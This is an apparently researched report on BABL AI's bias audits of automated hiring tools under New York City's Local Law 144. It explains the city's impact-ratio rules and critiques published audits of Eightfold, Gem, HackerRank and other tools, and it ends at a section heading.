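# BABL AI's bias audits of hiring tools under New York City's Local Law 144

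## What Local Law 144 requires and how BABL AI audits a tool

Local Law 144 is a New York City law about software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote, for example by scoring a résumé against a job description, ranking applicants or recommending whom to interview. The law's term for this software is "automated employment decision tool", which roughly means software whose score, classification or recommendation substantially assists or replaces human judgement. An employer may not use one unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year.

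The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and it took effect on 1 January 2023, before the city had settled exactly what a bias audit had to contain. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which writes and enforces the law's rules, set those requirements on 6 April 2023 in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), after two drafts and two public hearings. When it announced the final rule, DCWP also postponed enforcement again, to 5 July 2023, according to the National Law Review.

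BABL AI, a small auditing firm in Iowa City that has been in business since 2018, is one of the most frequent auditors under the law. Its chief executive, Shea Brown, signs reports as lead auditor. Brown explains in *How Do You Actually Conduct a Bias Audit?* (2026) that much of the firm's work is for vendors, the companies that sell hiring tools.

### Three duties

The employer is responsible for the yearly audit. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection states in its FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), that the vendor has no such duty, although a vendor may commission an audit of its own product. Once an audit is more than a year old, the employer has to stop using the tool or get a new audit.

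Before using the tool, employers must also post a summary of the audit, or a link to one, in the employment section of their website and keep it there for at least six months after they last use the tool. The summary includes the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the number of applicants and the results for each group. Employers must also post the date they began using the tool next to the summary.

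Finally, the employer must tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days before using such a tool, that it will be used and which qualifications or characteristics it will assess. A general notice on the careers page is enough. The notice must include instructions for requesting a different selection process or a disability accommodation, if one is available, but DCWP adds that its rules don't require employers to provide a different process. BABL AI's *NYC Bias Audit*, the firm's sales page for the service, overstates this requirement by listing the option of an alternative assessment among the things candidates must get.

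### Rates and ratios

DCWP requires auditors to calculate an impact ratio. They use the selection rate for a tool that moves people forward or sorts them into classes, and the scoring rate for a tool that gives scores.

selection rate = applicants in the group whom the tool moves forward (or puts in a given class) ÷ all applicants in the group

scoring rate = applicants in the group who score above the median of the whole sample ÷ all applicants in the group

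impact ratio = the group's rate ÷ the rate of the group with the highest rate

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of the men and 40 of the women advance. The men's selection rate is 0.5 and the women's is 0.4. Men have the higher rate, so their impact ratio is 1 by definition, and the women's is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

The scoring rate compares groups at the median score, which may be far from the cut-off that recruiters use. If an employer interviews only the top tenth of scorers, two groups could have similar scoring rates even though a much smaller share of one group gets interviews.

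A bias audit does the calculation by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two. The combinations can change the results considerably. In a hypothetical example from DCWP, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". By sex alone, the women's ratio is 0.82. In the combined table, Asian women have a scoring rate of 25% against 75% for Hispanic men, a ratio of 0.33. But that 25% is three women out of twelve, and the Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, a group of only four, also have the top rate of 75%. In groups this small, chance differences in one or two people's scores can put a group at the bottom of the table or make it the one all others are compared with.

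An auditor may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, because one selection can change a small group's ratio a lot. In another of DCWP's examples, with more than 2,500 applicants, the only ratio under 0.8 is 0.789, for Native American women, of whom the tool selected 7 out of 17. Had it selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. An auditor could drop this group, but would have to justify the omission in the summary and still print the group's size and selection rate, which would let readers calculate the missing ratio.

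The summary must also give the number of people the tool assessed whose sex or race nobody recorded. Every calculation excludes them, and they may well differ from the people included. Auditors at BNH.AI, another firm that worked on the first round of audits, explained why in a 2023 article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Applicants disclose these details voluntarily, and employers tend to have them more often for people who reached an interview, so the data is missing more often for low scorers than for high scorers. Readers can see from the count how many people were excluded, but not how they differ from the rest.

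### Whose data

By default, a bias audit uses historical data, meaning records of employers' real use of the tool. The records may come from several employers, which suits vendors with many customers. An employer can rely on an audit of pooled records only if it gave the auditor its own records or has never used the tool. DCWP sets no minimum contribution, so, as the IAPP article points out, almost any share seems to be enough, even if the applicants in the pool are very different from the employer's own.

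If there are not enough historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data, which DCWP defines as any data that are not historical. DCWP has set no standard for statistical significance, and its only requirement for test data is that the summary explain where they came from and why the auditor needed them.

DCWP's guidance says that auditors may not use inferred demographic data, such as race guessed from a surname. BABL AI's researchers report that officials told them, in a public question session and in later exchanges, that inference might be acceptable for test data, but DCWP's published answers do not support this exception. BABL AI wrote criteria to cover that case, and Brown still listed inference among a vendor's options in 2026.

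### No pass mark

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. Under this law, an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.4 can post the figure and keep using the tool. DCWP says that the law requires no specific action on the results, and that employers must look to federal, state and city discrimination law for their obligations.

Most people who read these tables apply the four-fifths rule instead. It comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, under which federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the top group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Adverse impact, also called disparate impact, means that a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages one group more than others. The women in the example above have a ratio of exactly 0.8, so they are not below the threshold. A lower ratio is a reason to investigate further, but Brown notes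 that it is not automatically a violation.

In 2026 the federal government moved to withdraw the rule's official basis. On 9 June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional because they encourage race-conscious decisions. OPM, the federal personnel office, cited that opinion when it removed the guidelines from its own hiring regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job-discrimination law, planned to rescind them too. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the rescission had gone to the White House for review. At that point the EEOC had not yet issued the rescission, so the guidelines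 were still formally in place at the commission.

None of this repeals the disparate impact provisions, which are in the Civil Rights Act itself. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that they still protect workers from unfair automated screening, despite the administration's attacks on them. The audits aren't directly affected either, because New York wrote the impact ratio into its own rules. But DCWP takes its race and sex categories from the EEO-1, a workforce report that employers file with the EEOC every year, and the law firm Ogletree Deakins lists ending that report among the commission's plans. If the report ends, the city may have to restate its categories.

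### How an audit proceeds

DCWP specifies what an audit must calculate and leaves the rest to the auditor. For the rest, BABL AI uses a method that Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) call the criterion audit in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*. The auditor compares a company's evidence with a fixed, public list of criteria and decides whether the company has met each one. All six of the paper's authors, including Brown, work for BABL AI, and they disclose this in the paper.

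The auditors begin with scoping, using a questionnaire or interviews to learn what the tool does and whether anybody has tested it for bias. BABL AI's *Conducting third-party audits for automated employment decision tools*, a case study on the British government's website, describes this step as a check on whether the company is ready. A company that has not tested enough gets guidance on how to prepare, and the audit itself starts later.

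The company then uploads test results, policies, meeting minutes and a risk assessment. It does not install anything or give the auditors a connection to its software. The auditors check these documents against the criteria, ask for more where the evidence is insufficient, and form a preliminary view.

Next, the auditors try to verify that the documents are true. They interview the staff who worked on the bias tests and the risk assessment, watch selected parts of the analysis, and inspect samples of the test data. In an interview, they may ask someone to rerun a calculation in front of them. They seek "reasonable assurance" that the company's statements contain no material misstatement, whether from fraud or error. The phrase comes from accounting and means a high level of confidence, but not a guarantee. BABL AI acknowledges that companies "can still lie, hide problems, or modify testing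 results" without its auditors noticing.

The audit ends with an opinion of Pass, Minor Remediations or Fail. BABL AI then drafts the public report, which the company may check for factual errors before it is published. According to the firm's sales page, the process usually takes two to three weeks once the documents are complete. By 2026, Brown was quoting five to eight weeks from kickoff to final report under ISAE 3000, an international standard that accountants use to vouch for things other than financial statements.

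The public reports cannot show how often tools fail. In the appendix to its *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023), on a product of the vendor Eightfold, BABL AI explains that it drafts a report and certifies the tool if the company passes. Companies that are not ready have already dropped out at the scoping stage. The reports found online are therefore likely to be passes, whatever the true failure rate is.

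### The criteria

The list has three parts, and only the first, disparate impact quantification, covers something the law explicitly requires. That part's eight criteria follow the choices a tester makes when calculating an impact ratio. The company has to define the tool, justify the dataset, disclose how it collected demographic details, and say what counts as a good outcome for a candidate and why. It must list every setting customers can change and say which ones affect results. It must also report the uncertainty of its ratios, for instance with error bars. For selection rates, but not scoring rates, it must test whether the gap between groups is statistically significant, using a binomial z-test for samples of 30 or more and Fisher's exact test for smaller ones.

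For the governance part of the audit, the company must show that a committee or a named person is accountable for disparate impact, and that they had defined duties and had carried them out before the audit began. The committee or person also needs real influence over changes to the product.

For the risk assessment part, the company must have a written assessment less than a year old. The company must look for sources of bias at every stage of the tool's life, consider them from the standpoint of several affected groups, and rate them on more than one scale, such as likelihood and severity.

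Lam and colleagues added governance and risk assessment because they doubt that a ratio means much without them. They give the example of a tool that shows candidates to recruiters in pages, where people on the first page get far more calls than people on the second. A tester who had only the scores would miss this problem. If the risk assessment reveals it, the auditor doing that assessment should tell the auditor checking the ratios, who can then ask whether the company's measure of "selected" takes page position into account.

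### Who runs the tests

The vendor or its contractor usually tests the tool, and BABL AI examines how they did it rather than running its own tests. For the Eightfold report, the contractor TruEra did the calculations. Brown (2023), in *AI HireTech Vendor*, presents this arrangement as the selling point, arguing that hands-on testing by outside experts is slow and expensive, while yes-or-no criteria let vendors and employers do their own testing and have trained auditors verify it.

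DCWP requires a bias audit to contain the calculations but doesn't specify who must perform them. In both of its worked examples, however, the independent auditor is given the data and conducts the audit on them. BABL AI's reading relies on the law's broader definition of a bias audit as an "impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". Nothing DCWP has published rules out that reading, but it is less clear whether the city intended it.

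Lam and colleagues defend the arrangement on grounds of independence as well as cost. They argue that an auditor who runs the tests has to judge their own work and may lack the distance to do so, but they grant that direct testing may be a better safeguard against rubber-stamping. BABL AI now also sells "direct engagements", in which it takes the measurements itself, and Brown has since called these more thorough and the stronger evidence of due diligence. He is probably right, because an auditor who only watches selected steps and samples the data depends on the company for everything else.

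### What PASS means

A PASS in one of these reports is the auditors' opinion that the company's bias tests and results satisfy BABL AI's criteria in all material respects, and that there are reasonable grounds to believe them. The size of a ratio matters only if it falls below 0.8, in which case the company has to show "justification for why the disfavored group is disadvantaged". If the auditors accept the justification, the tool passes, whether the ratio is 0.79 or 0.5.

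BABL AI defines a justification as a compelling reason with "normative force, as opposed to solely explanatory power". A vendor therefore has to give a reason why a gap is acceptable. Explaining its cause, for example that fewer women in the sample had a certain degree, is not enough. This standard is demanding on paper, but applying it depends entirely on the auditor's judgement.

In its Eightfold report, BABL AI states that it does not certify the model as "bias-free", ensure adequate testing for any protected group beyond race, ethnicity and sex, or judge whether the model meets the legal definition of a covered tool.

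### The model from finance, and who pays

The criterion audit is modelled on the financial audit, in which a company prepares its own accounts and an outside auditor checks them against known standards, so that investors can rely on the auditor's opinion without seeing the ledgers. Lam and colleagues want algorithm audits to work the same way. They argue that a public, narrow list of criteria shows readers what an opinion covers, lets them compare auditors, and makes it feasible to audit organisations that run dozens or hundreds of algorithms. They contrast this with common practice in algorithm auditing, where client confidentiality keeps both methods and results private.

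Financial auditors follow standards written by other bodies, and they are backed by regulators and, as Lam and colleagues put it, two hundred years of precedent on independence. BABL AI, by contrast, wrote its own criteria and certifies its own auditors. Lam and colleagues concede that audits under their framework may suffer in quality until an oversight system exists, and that even a simple pass or fail is hard to interpret without agreed norms for what it means.

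DCWP disqualifies an auditor who helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, who has an employment relationship with the employer or vendor during the audit, or who has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. It keeps no list of approved auditors. BABL AI declares itself independent under this test, under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, the US law on financial auditors, and under the definitions of ForHumanity, an organisation that writes audit criteria for AI. Brown co-wrote ForHumanity's 2021 report on Local Law 144. The company under audit pays the fee, which BABL AI says is for the assessment and is "unrelated to the decision rendered".

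Companies also pay their own auditors in financial auditing, so a fee from the auditee does not discredit an audit, but it does put pressure on the auditor. The law requires companies to buy an audit every year, and Brown himself describes the relationship with the auditor as "an ongoing compliance partnership". The scoping stage adds to the pressure because BABL AI coaches companies on how to calculate selection rates and impact ratios before it audits their calculations. Lam and colleagues warn more broadly of "opinion shopping", in which companies look for the auditor most likely to approve. They see almost nothing to stop auditors from trying to win clients by making their audits easy to pass. An auditor who follows stricter independence rules than the city's takes a business risk, and Lam and colleagues write that the incentive under Local Law 144 is to do only the minimum.

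## The audit of Eightfold's matching model

The data storage company NetApp uses Eightfold software that it says can give an initial ranking of candidates. NetApp posted BABL AI's report on the software, which is dated 16 May 2023, about seven weeks before enforcement of Local Law 144 began.

The Eightfold Matching Model compares a candidate's skills and experience with a job's requirements and produces a match score from 0 to 5 in half-point steps. Recruiters can sort applicants by score or view them in any order. Eightfold points out that the score measures a person's match with a particular job, so the same person can score 4.5 for one opening and 2 for another.

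### The 2023 results

The contractor TruEra ran the tests in early March 2023, using applications that Eightfold had pooled from across its customers. The applications were to US job openings from January 2021 to December 2022. The tables count each application separately, so a person who applied for ten jobs counts ten times. Customers or applicants supplied the demographic details, and none were inferred.

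Across 16.2 million applications, BABL AI reports nearly equal scoring rates for men (51.4%) and women (50.8%), with an impact ratio of 0.987. The gaps are wider by race, based on 10.6 million applications. Black applicants have the highest rate, 69.3%, which makes them the comparison group, and white applicants have the lowest, 61.1%, for an impact ratio of 0.881.

In the combined table, Black women score above the median most often (72.4% of the time) and white women least often (60.1%). The white women's ratio, 0.830, is the lowest in the report. The rate for Black men is 62.8%, almost ten points lower than for Black women, so the high rate for Black applicants as a whole comes mostly from the women.

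All three parts of the audit passed. No ratio fell below 0.8, so Eightfold didn't have to justify any of the gaps.

### Scoring rates that are too high

At most half of a sample can score above its own median, yet every racial group in the report has a scoring rate above 61%, and the average across the race table is about 65%. The rates for men and women are also both slightly over half.

One possible explanation is that TruEra took the median from a wider set of applications, including many with no demographic details, and that those tended to score lower. The other is that TruEra counted scores equal to the median as above it. The model has only eleven possible scores, so a large share of applications will score exactly the median, and counting them this way could push the rate well past half. The 2023 report doesn't say what TruEra did.

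Later reports on the same model partly explain the 2023 figures. BABL AI's March 2025 report defines the scoring rate as the share above the median "of the population", and its rates are again around 60% or higher. Eightfold's *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026), a web page on the March 2026 audit, defines it as the share "at or above the overall median score of the full population", which combines both explanations. Eightfold ran the later tests itself, so its method may differ from TruEra's, but ties probably account for at least part of the 2023 figures too.

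Whether scores at the median count as above it affects the ratios. Suppose 35% of men and 30% of women score above the median, and another 30% of men and 32% of women score exactly at it. DCWP's definition counts only scores above the median, so the women's ratio is 0.30/0.35 = 0.86. If ties also count, it is 0.62/0.65 = 0.95. Counting ties won't always shrink a gap this much, but it raises every group's rate, so the same gap in percentage points gives a ratio closer to 1. BABL AI's own 2023 criteria also defined the scoring rate as the share above the sample median, and the report gives that criterion a PASS.

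### Unknown applicants, error bars and old data

The version NetApp posted says the calculations left out applicants whose sex or race is unknown, but it doesn't give the required count of them.

We can use the tables to estimate the scoring rate for applications that record sex but not race. About 10 million applications record both, and their average scoring rate is 65%. Another 6.2 million record only sex. The table by sex averages 51%, so those 6.2 million must have a rate of about 28%, unless TruEra used a different median for each table. The same calculation on the 2025 figures gives 53% for applications without race, compared with 66% for those with both. This fits the BNH.AI auditors' warning that demographic details are missing more often for low scorers. The race ratios therefore describe a group of applicants who scored unusually well.

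The report also has no error bars, although one criterion requires an uncertainty analysis. Eightfold may have shown the auditors one privately, since the criteria concern the evidence the auditors see. The omission is minor because the samples are so large. Even for the smallest combined group, 11,847 applications from Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women, the standard error of the scoring rate is about 0.4 percentage points. The missing demographic data are a far bigger source of uncertainty, and error bars for sampling error would not reflect it.

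The criterion on the age of the data is harder to interpret. It requires evidence that the data were "within one year of the start date of the disparate impact testing". TruEra's data covered two years, and roughly the first fourteen months were more than a year old when testing began. Eightfold should not have passed if the criterion applies to all the data, but it passed easily if only the most recent data count, because the last applications were about two months old. The criterion could also mean that the dataset had to be assembled within the year, whatever the dates of the applications in it. BABL AI doesn't explain which it meant. The city sets no age limit, so this was BABL AI's own addition, and the firm had dropped it by 2025. The later criteria require the analysis to be less than a year old and the company to describe the period its data cover.

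### The later audits of the model

BABL AI has audited the model every year since, and it has passed each time. The gaps between racial groups are narrower in the 2025 and 2026 results. White applicants no longer rank last, and Asian women now have the lowest ratio in the combined table. These differences may be due to changes in the model, a shift in Eightfold's mix of customers, or the change of tester. The 2025 criteria required Eightfold to give the auditors evidence of improvements to its analysis since the last audit, but the public report doesn't describe any.

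The later reports do include the number of applications with missing demographic data. In the 2025 audit, 53.2 million applications had no recorded sex and 60.3 million had no recorded race. By 2026 the figures were 75.0 million and 85.6 million, so the race table covers only about 15% of the applications.

The published figures also contain mistakes. The 2025 report gives men a ratio of 0.932, but the rates beside it, 0.599 and 0.624, give 0.960. It also lists 50.9 million applications with "at least" one of sex or race unknown, which is impossible if 60.3 million have no race. The number would fit applications that lack both. Correcting these mistakes would not have changed the verdict, but accurate calculations were one of the criteria that BABL AI marked as passed. Eightfold's 2026 page wrongly states that women outscored men in every racial group, while its table shows Asian women at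 62.1% and Asian men at 64.1%.

### What a pooled audit tells an applicant

Someone applying to NetApp can learn from the 2023 report how the model scored applicants across Eightfold's customers, but not how it scores NetApp's applicants. The report doesn't name the customers or give the number of applications from each. It lists employer settings that affect the score, including the required skills, the seniority level and the wording of the job description, and says the tests covered "a variety of system settings" used by unknown decision-makers. The trading firm Jump Trading posts BABL AI's pooled 2025 report, so its applicants can't learn how the model scores applicants to that firm either. Applicants to NetApp can ask for a selection process without the tool.

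A pooled ratio can look acceptable even when some jobs have serious gaps. Bommasani et al. (2026) studied 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at employers that used another vendor's tool, pymetrics. According to eWeek's *Stanford Study*, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in about one in ten positions, and those positions accounted for 26% of Black candidates. Eightfold's model may behave differently, but the pooled tables in its audit would not show such a pattern if it existed.

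Morgan Stanley instead had its own use of the Eightfold model audited. The auditor, the statistical consultancy BLDS, did the calculations itself on 956,931 applications to the bank over one year. In BLDS's *Bias Audit of Morgan Stanley’s Use of Eightfold Model for Scoring Applicants* (2025), every group's scoring rate is below 40%, as expected when many scores tie at the median and the auditor counts only those above it.

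| | Pooled, 2023 | Pooled, 2025 | Pooled, 2026 | Morgan Stanley, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the tests | TruEra | Eightfold | Eightfold | BLDS |
| Applications with known sex | 16.2 million | 21.5 million | 23.8 million | 0.9 million |
| Sex unknown | not given | 71% | 76% | 5% |
| Race unknown | not given | 79% | 85% | 47% |
| Lowest ratio by race | 0.881 (white) | 0.957 (Asian) | 0.938 (Asian) | 0.926 (white) |
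| Lowest combined ratio | 0.830 (white women) | 0.907 (Asian women) | 0.880 (Asian women) | 0.869 (white women) |

BLDS also repeated the calculation with a separate median for each job, and the lowest ratio rose from 0.869 to 0.924. BLDS considers this version more accurate, and Eightfold's description of the score supports that view. If a score measures the fit between a person and a job, comparing it with the median for all jobs gives a result that reflects both how the model treats a group and which kinds of jobs the group applies for. DCWP's method uses the overall median, so BLDS reported both results.

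One advantage of pooling is that it makes small groups large enough to measure. Morgan Stanley had 593 applications from Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander candidates, while the 2023 pool had 27,299. BLDS left this group and Native American applicants out of the ratios, as the 2% rule allows, reasoning that a tiny group might become the comparison group for everyone else. That would not have happened here, because neither group had the highest rate. Dividing the published rates gives Native American women a ratio of 0.79, below the four-fifths threshold, although two or three more high scores among their 525 applications would have lifted it above 0.8. BLDS's conclusion that no ratio falls below 0.80 holds only for the groups it included.

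### The dispute over PASS

The most thorough study of audits under the law is *Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, which appeared in June 2025. The six researchers tried to collect every bias audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city keeps no public register, so they spent hundreds of hours searching employers' careers pages and auditors' websites. They found 44 reports, which they split into 116 audits by counting each combination of tool and position separately. They combined the results into one dataset and checked each entry against the original. BABL AI had done 16% of the reports, behind Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group with 20% each.

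Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data was in the audit it posted. They also found apparently identical results in reports that different companies, including JetBlue and Pfizer, posted for tools from the vendor HireVue. One possible cause is that the audits pooled data from several employers.

They aim their criticism of pass verdicts at BABL AI, although they identify the firm only through their references. They object that an auditor declared tools to have "passed" when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and cite the 2023 and 2024 Eightfold audits. They also found no published audit by this auditor that was described as a fail, but this is weak evidence of leniency because BABL AI drafts a report only after a company passes. Their objection about missing data is much stronger. They show that missing data could push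 many of the ratios in their dataset below 0.8, and the counts in Eightfold's later audits make the scale of the problem clear.

BABL AI states in each report that a PASS does not certify the model as "bias-free", but this statement comes after the verdict. Eightfold opens its 2026 page with "We passed" and a promise of "no summaries, no spin", and puts the audit's limits near the bottom.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits include verdicts, because job seekers and policymakers need a result they can understand, provided that auditors publish clear guidelines for reaching it. BABL AI largely meets that condition by printing its criteria in every report. But the criteria require a company to count applicants whose demographic details are unknown without limiting how many there can be, so a tool can pass with race missing for 85% of applications. Gerchick and colleagues also want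 auditors to calculate scoring rates for people who did not disclose their details. For Eightfold, those rates would show directly whether these applicants score as poorly as the 2023 tables imply.

### A verdict with a warning

BABL AI's newest Eightfold report, dated 29 June 2026, covers a different product, AI Interviewer. The product uses a language model to question candidates aloud, transcribes their answers, and scores the transcript with another language model. Hiring managers see only the overall score. The product passed, with a ratio of 0.990 for women in real interviews from 2025. Eightfold also tested by age, which the law doesn't require, and found a ratio of 0.902 for candidates under 40 compared with those over 40. The ages were inferred, and the older group had only 121 people.

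There weren't enough real data to test by race, so Eightfold had a language model play the candidates. It gave the model twelve personas, such as "anxious" and "evasive", and signalled race only through the candidate's name. The lowest ratio by race was 0.963. BABL AI warned that real interviews may differ from the synthetic ones. It put the warning prominently beside its opinion, under the heading "Emphasis of Matter", which financial auditors use to draw attention to a problem without changing their verdict. Speech is one important difference. A test that changes only the name can show whether the scoring model reacts to names, but not whether the transcription makes more mistakes with some groups' accents, which could lower real candidates' scores.

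## The audits of Gem, RippleMatch, HackerRank and pymetrics

Some employers that aren't Eightfold customers also post BABL AI's reports. Okta, which sells login software, posts one on Gem, a tool that ranks résumés. The bank Standard Chartered posts one on pymetrics, which assesses candidates through online games, and the media company Paramount posted an earlier edition of the same audit. RippleMatch and HackerRank publish the audits of their own products. There may be other audits, since the city keeps no register.

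| Tool | Posted by | Date of audit |
|---|---|---|
| Gem AI Ranking | Okta | 12 November 2024 |
| pymetrics | Standard Chartered | 17 July 2025 |
| pymetrics | Paramount | 29 June 2023 |
| HackerRank plagiarism detection and image analysis | HackerRank | 22 July 2024 |
| RippleMatch Fit Score | RippleMatch | 2024 |
| Eightfold Matching Model | Eightfold | March 2026 |
| Eightfold Matching Model | Jump Trading | March 2025 |
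| Eightfold Matching Model | NetApp | 16 May 2023 |

### Gem's résumé ranking

A recruiter who uses Gem writes the criteria for a job and gives each one a weight. A large language model scores every résumé from 0 to 100% against the criteria, and the recruiter sees a ranked list. Gem ran the bias tests itself in September 2024, and BABL AI gave Gem a pass on all three parts of the audit.

| Group | Impact ratio | Scoring rate | Applicants |
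|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1.000 | 0.502 | 7,903 |
| Women | 0.927 | 0.465 | 3,946 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | none | 0.571 | 21 |
| Multiracial | 1.000 | 0.500 | 322 |
| Asian | 0.993 | 0.496 | 8,438 |
| White | 0.962 | 0.481 | 1,649 |
| Hispanic | 0.902 | 0.451 | 512 |
| Black | 0.867 | 0.433 | 420 |
| Native American or Alaska Native | none | 0.421 | 19 |

Most of these rates are close to one half, as expected when the cutoff is the median. In the combined table, Black men have the lowest ratio, 0.834, relative to Asian men.

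Gem's sample is about a thousandth the size of Eightfold's, so chance affects its results far more. As with Eightfold, the public report gives no error bars. The published counts give a 95% interval of roughly 0.74 to 1.01 for the impact ratio for Black applicants, a range that includes both values below the four-fifths threshold and no gap. The interval is wide partly because the comparison group has only 322 people. The scoring rate for Black applicants is six points lower than the rate for Asian applicants, who make up three quarters of the sample. A gap this large would arise by chance about once in eighty times. The gap between men and women is even less likely to be due to chance. BABL AI marked its significance criterion "N/A" for Gem because the criterion applies only to selection rates.

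The applications date from December 2018 to September 2024. Employers were almost certainly not ranking résumés with this kind of language model in 2018, so Gem presumably ran the tool on the older applications later. Rescored applications are not records of an employer's real use of the tool, so it's doubtful that they qualify as historical data. If they count as test data, the summary should explain why Gem needed them, but it doesn't.

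The report doesn't name the employers whose applicants Gem scored. Gem tested only the default weights, and an Okta recruiter who changes them or writes unusual criteria could get quite different impact ratios.

### What the 2% option does to Gem's ratios

The 21 Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander applicants had the highest scoring rate by race. They are about 0.2% of the applicants in the table, so Gem could leave them out, and the multiracial group became the comparison group instead. If they had been the comparison group, the ratio would have been 0.433/0.571 = 0.76 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Hispanic applicants, and Gem would have had to justify both gaps to pass.

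Leaving them out was still reasonable. The rate of 0.571 means that 12 of the 21 people scored above the median. If one fewer had, the rate would be 0.524 and the Black ratio 0.83. If two fewer had, the group would no longer have the highest rate. The standard error on the group's rate is about 11 percentage points, so comparing every other group with this one would make their ratios depend on chance differences in a few people's scores.

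The option is less welcome in the combined table, where it removes the ratios for Black women (124 applicants) and Hispanic women (137), two groups that a bias audit ought to cover. Their published scoring rates give ratios of 0.89 and 0.87. The option also removes the 97 multiracial women, whose scoring rate was 0.536. Measured against that rate, Black men would have a ratio of 0.79 instead of 0.834. A group of 97 is still small, but this comparison is much harder to dismiss than one with a group of 21.

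### Applicants with no recorded race

Gem had no race on record for 4,565 of its 15,946 applicants, or 29%. Gerchick and colleagues devised a way to show how much such gaps could matter. They take one group at a time and suppose that every applicant of unknown race belongs to it. The group's rate is lowest if the tool selected none of those applicants and highest if it selected all of them:

lowest rate = known selected ÷ (known applicants + unknowns)

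highest rate = (known selected + unknowns) ÷ (known applicants + unknowns)

They then divide both rates by the top group's published rate, which they hold fixed. For a scoring tool, "selected" means scoring above the median.

Of Gem's 420 Black applicants, 182 scored above the median. If all 4,565 applicants of unknown race were also Black, the share of Black applicants scoring above the median would be between 182/4,985 = 0.037, if none of the added applicants did, and 4,747/4,985 = 0.952, if all of them did. Dividing by the top group's rate of 0.500 gives an impact ratio between 0.07 and 1.90.

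Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption, that all the unknown applicants are Black, is unlikely to hold. They also tried a milder one, that the unknowns have the same racial mix as the other applicants. About 168 of Gem's unknowns would then be Black, and the impact ratio could lie between about 0.62 and 1.19. Across the audits that disclosed missing data, 70% of impact ratios could fall below 0.8 under the first assumption and 28% under the second. Gerchick and colleagues featured the first because it required them to assume the least, and because the literature they reviewed suggested that people who withhold their details differ from those who give them.

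Even the milder bounds are extreme, since they assume that all or none of the missing people scored well. Gem's ratio would fall below 0.8 only if no more than 53 of the 168 missing Black applicants scored above the median. That is under a third, compared with 43% of the Black applicants whose race Gem knew. A difference of that size is possible, and the Eightfold figures suggest a much bigger one.

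For a tool that gives scores, the median can also narrow the bounds. If Gem took the median over all 15,946 applicants, at most half of them, or 7,973, could score above it. About 5,570 applicants with a recorded race did, so at most 53% of the applicants of unknown race could have. The ratio for Black applicants could then be no higher than 1.04, even if every applicant of unknown race were Black. BABL AI refers to the median "of the population" without making clear whether it includes applicants of unknown race.

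RippleMatch's Fit Score also runs from 0 to 100. Its audit used a sample of records from the live product, so the results depend partly on how the sample was drawn. Gerchick and colleagues found that the 2024 audit used more recent data than the 2023 audit. HackerRank's plagiarism audit did not use more recent data than its predecessor.

### HackerRank's plagiarism flags

HackerRank sells coding tests. Its plagiarism detector tracks how a candidate's code changes during the test and flags signs of outside help. The employer can review a replay and decide what to do. The detector is off by default. HackerRank advises customers that the detector probably counts as an automated employment decision tool if they automatically reject flagged candidates, but not if a flag is one factor among many.

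Most hiring tools pick out people to move forward, so a high selection rate is good for a group. HackerRank's tools instead pick out suspected cheats. Gerchick and colleagues left these tools out of their analysis of impact ratios because selection was not the preferred outcome. However, BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results of the HackerRank's Plagiarism Detection System* (2024) counts candidates as selected if the tool does *not* flag them, so a lower published ratio is worse for the group, as it is with most hiring tools.

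This definition makes gaps look small. The detector left 76.2% of Black candidates and 86.0% of Hispanic candidates unflagged, a ratio of 0.886. (The report prints 0.866, probably an error.) But it flagged 23.8% of Black candidates and 14.0% of Hispanic candidates, so the rate for Black candidates was 1.7 times as high. The four-fifths rule is easy to satisfy when most people get the good outcome. A tool could flag a fifth of one group and nobody in another and still satisfy it, with a ratio of exactly 0.8.

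A higher flag rate for one group doesn't show that the detector is unfair, because the groups may have cheated at different rates. According to HackerRank's help page *AI Plagiarism Detection*, flags are correct 85% of the time, so about 15 in every 100 are wrong. An audit of flag rates alone can't show whether those mistakes fall more heavily on some groups, which is the most important fairness question.

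HackerRank had no self-reported demographic data, so it used open-source software to infer race and sex from names. Random errors in those inferences would mix the groups together and make their flag rates look more alike than they are. BABL AI drew attention to the inferred labels and the limited data in an "Emphasis of Matter", and passed the tool without modifying its opinion.

The 2024 audit relied on a test that HackerRank ran on 10 May 2023, using data from November 2022 to February 2023. BABL AI's criteria require testing less than a year old unless the company can justify an older test, and this one was fourteen months old. Because the law sets no limit on the age of a test, the second audit could review the first year's numbers again.

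The combined table has more serious mistakes. It repeats the figures for Black men as the figures for Black women, listing 807 candidates in each group with identical rates, although the table by race has only 1,070 Black candidates in all. The figures for white and Asian candidates also appear to be swapped between the two tables. HackerRank publishes the report as a web page, so it may have introduced some of these errors when it copied the tables.

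### Every photo passes

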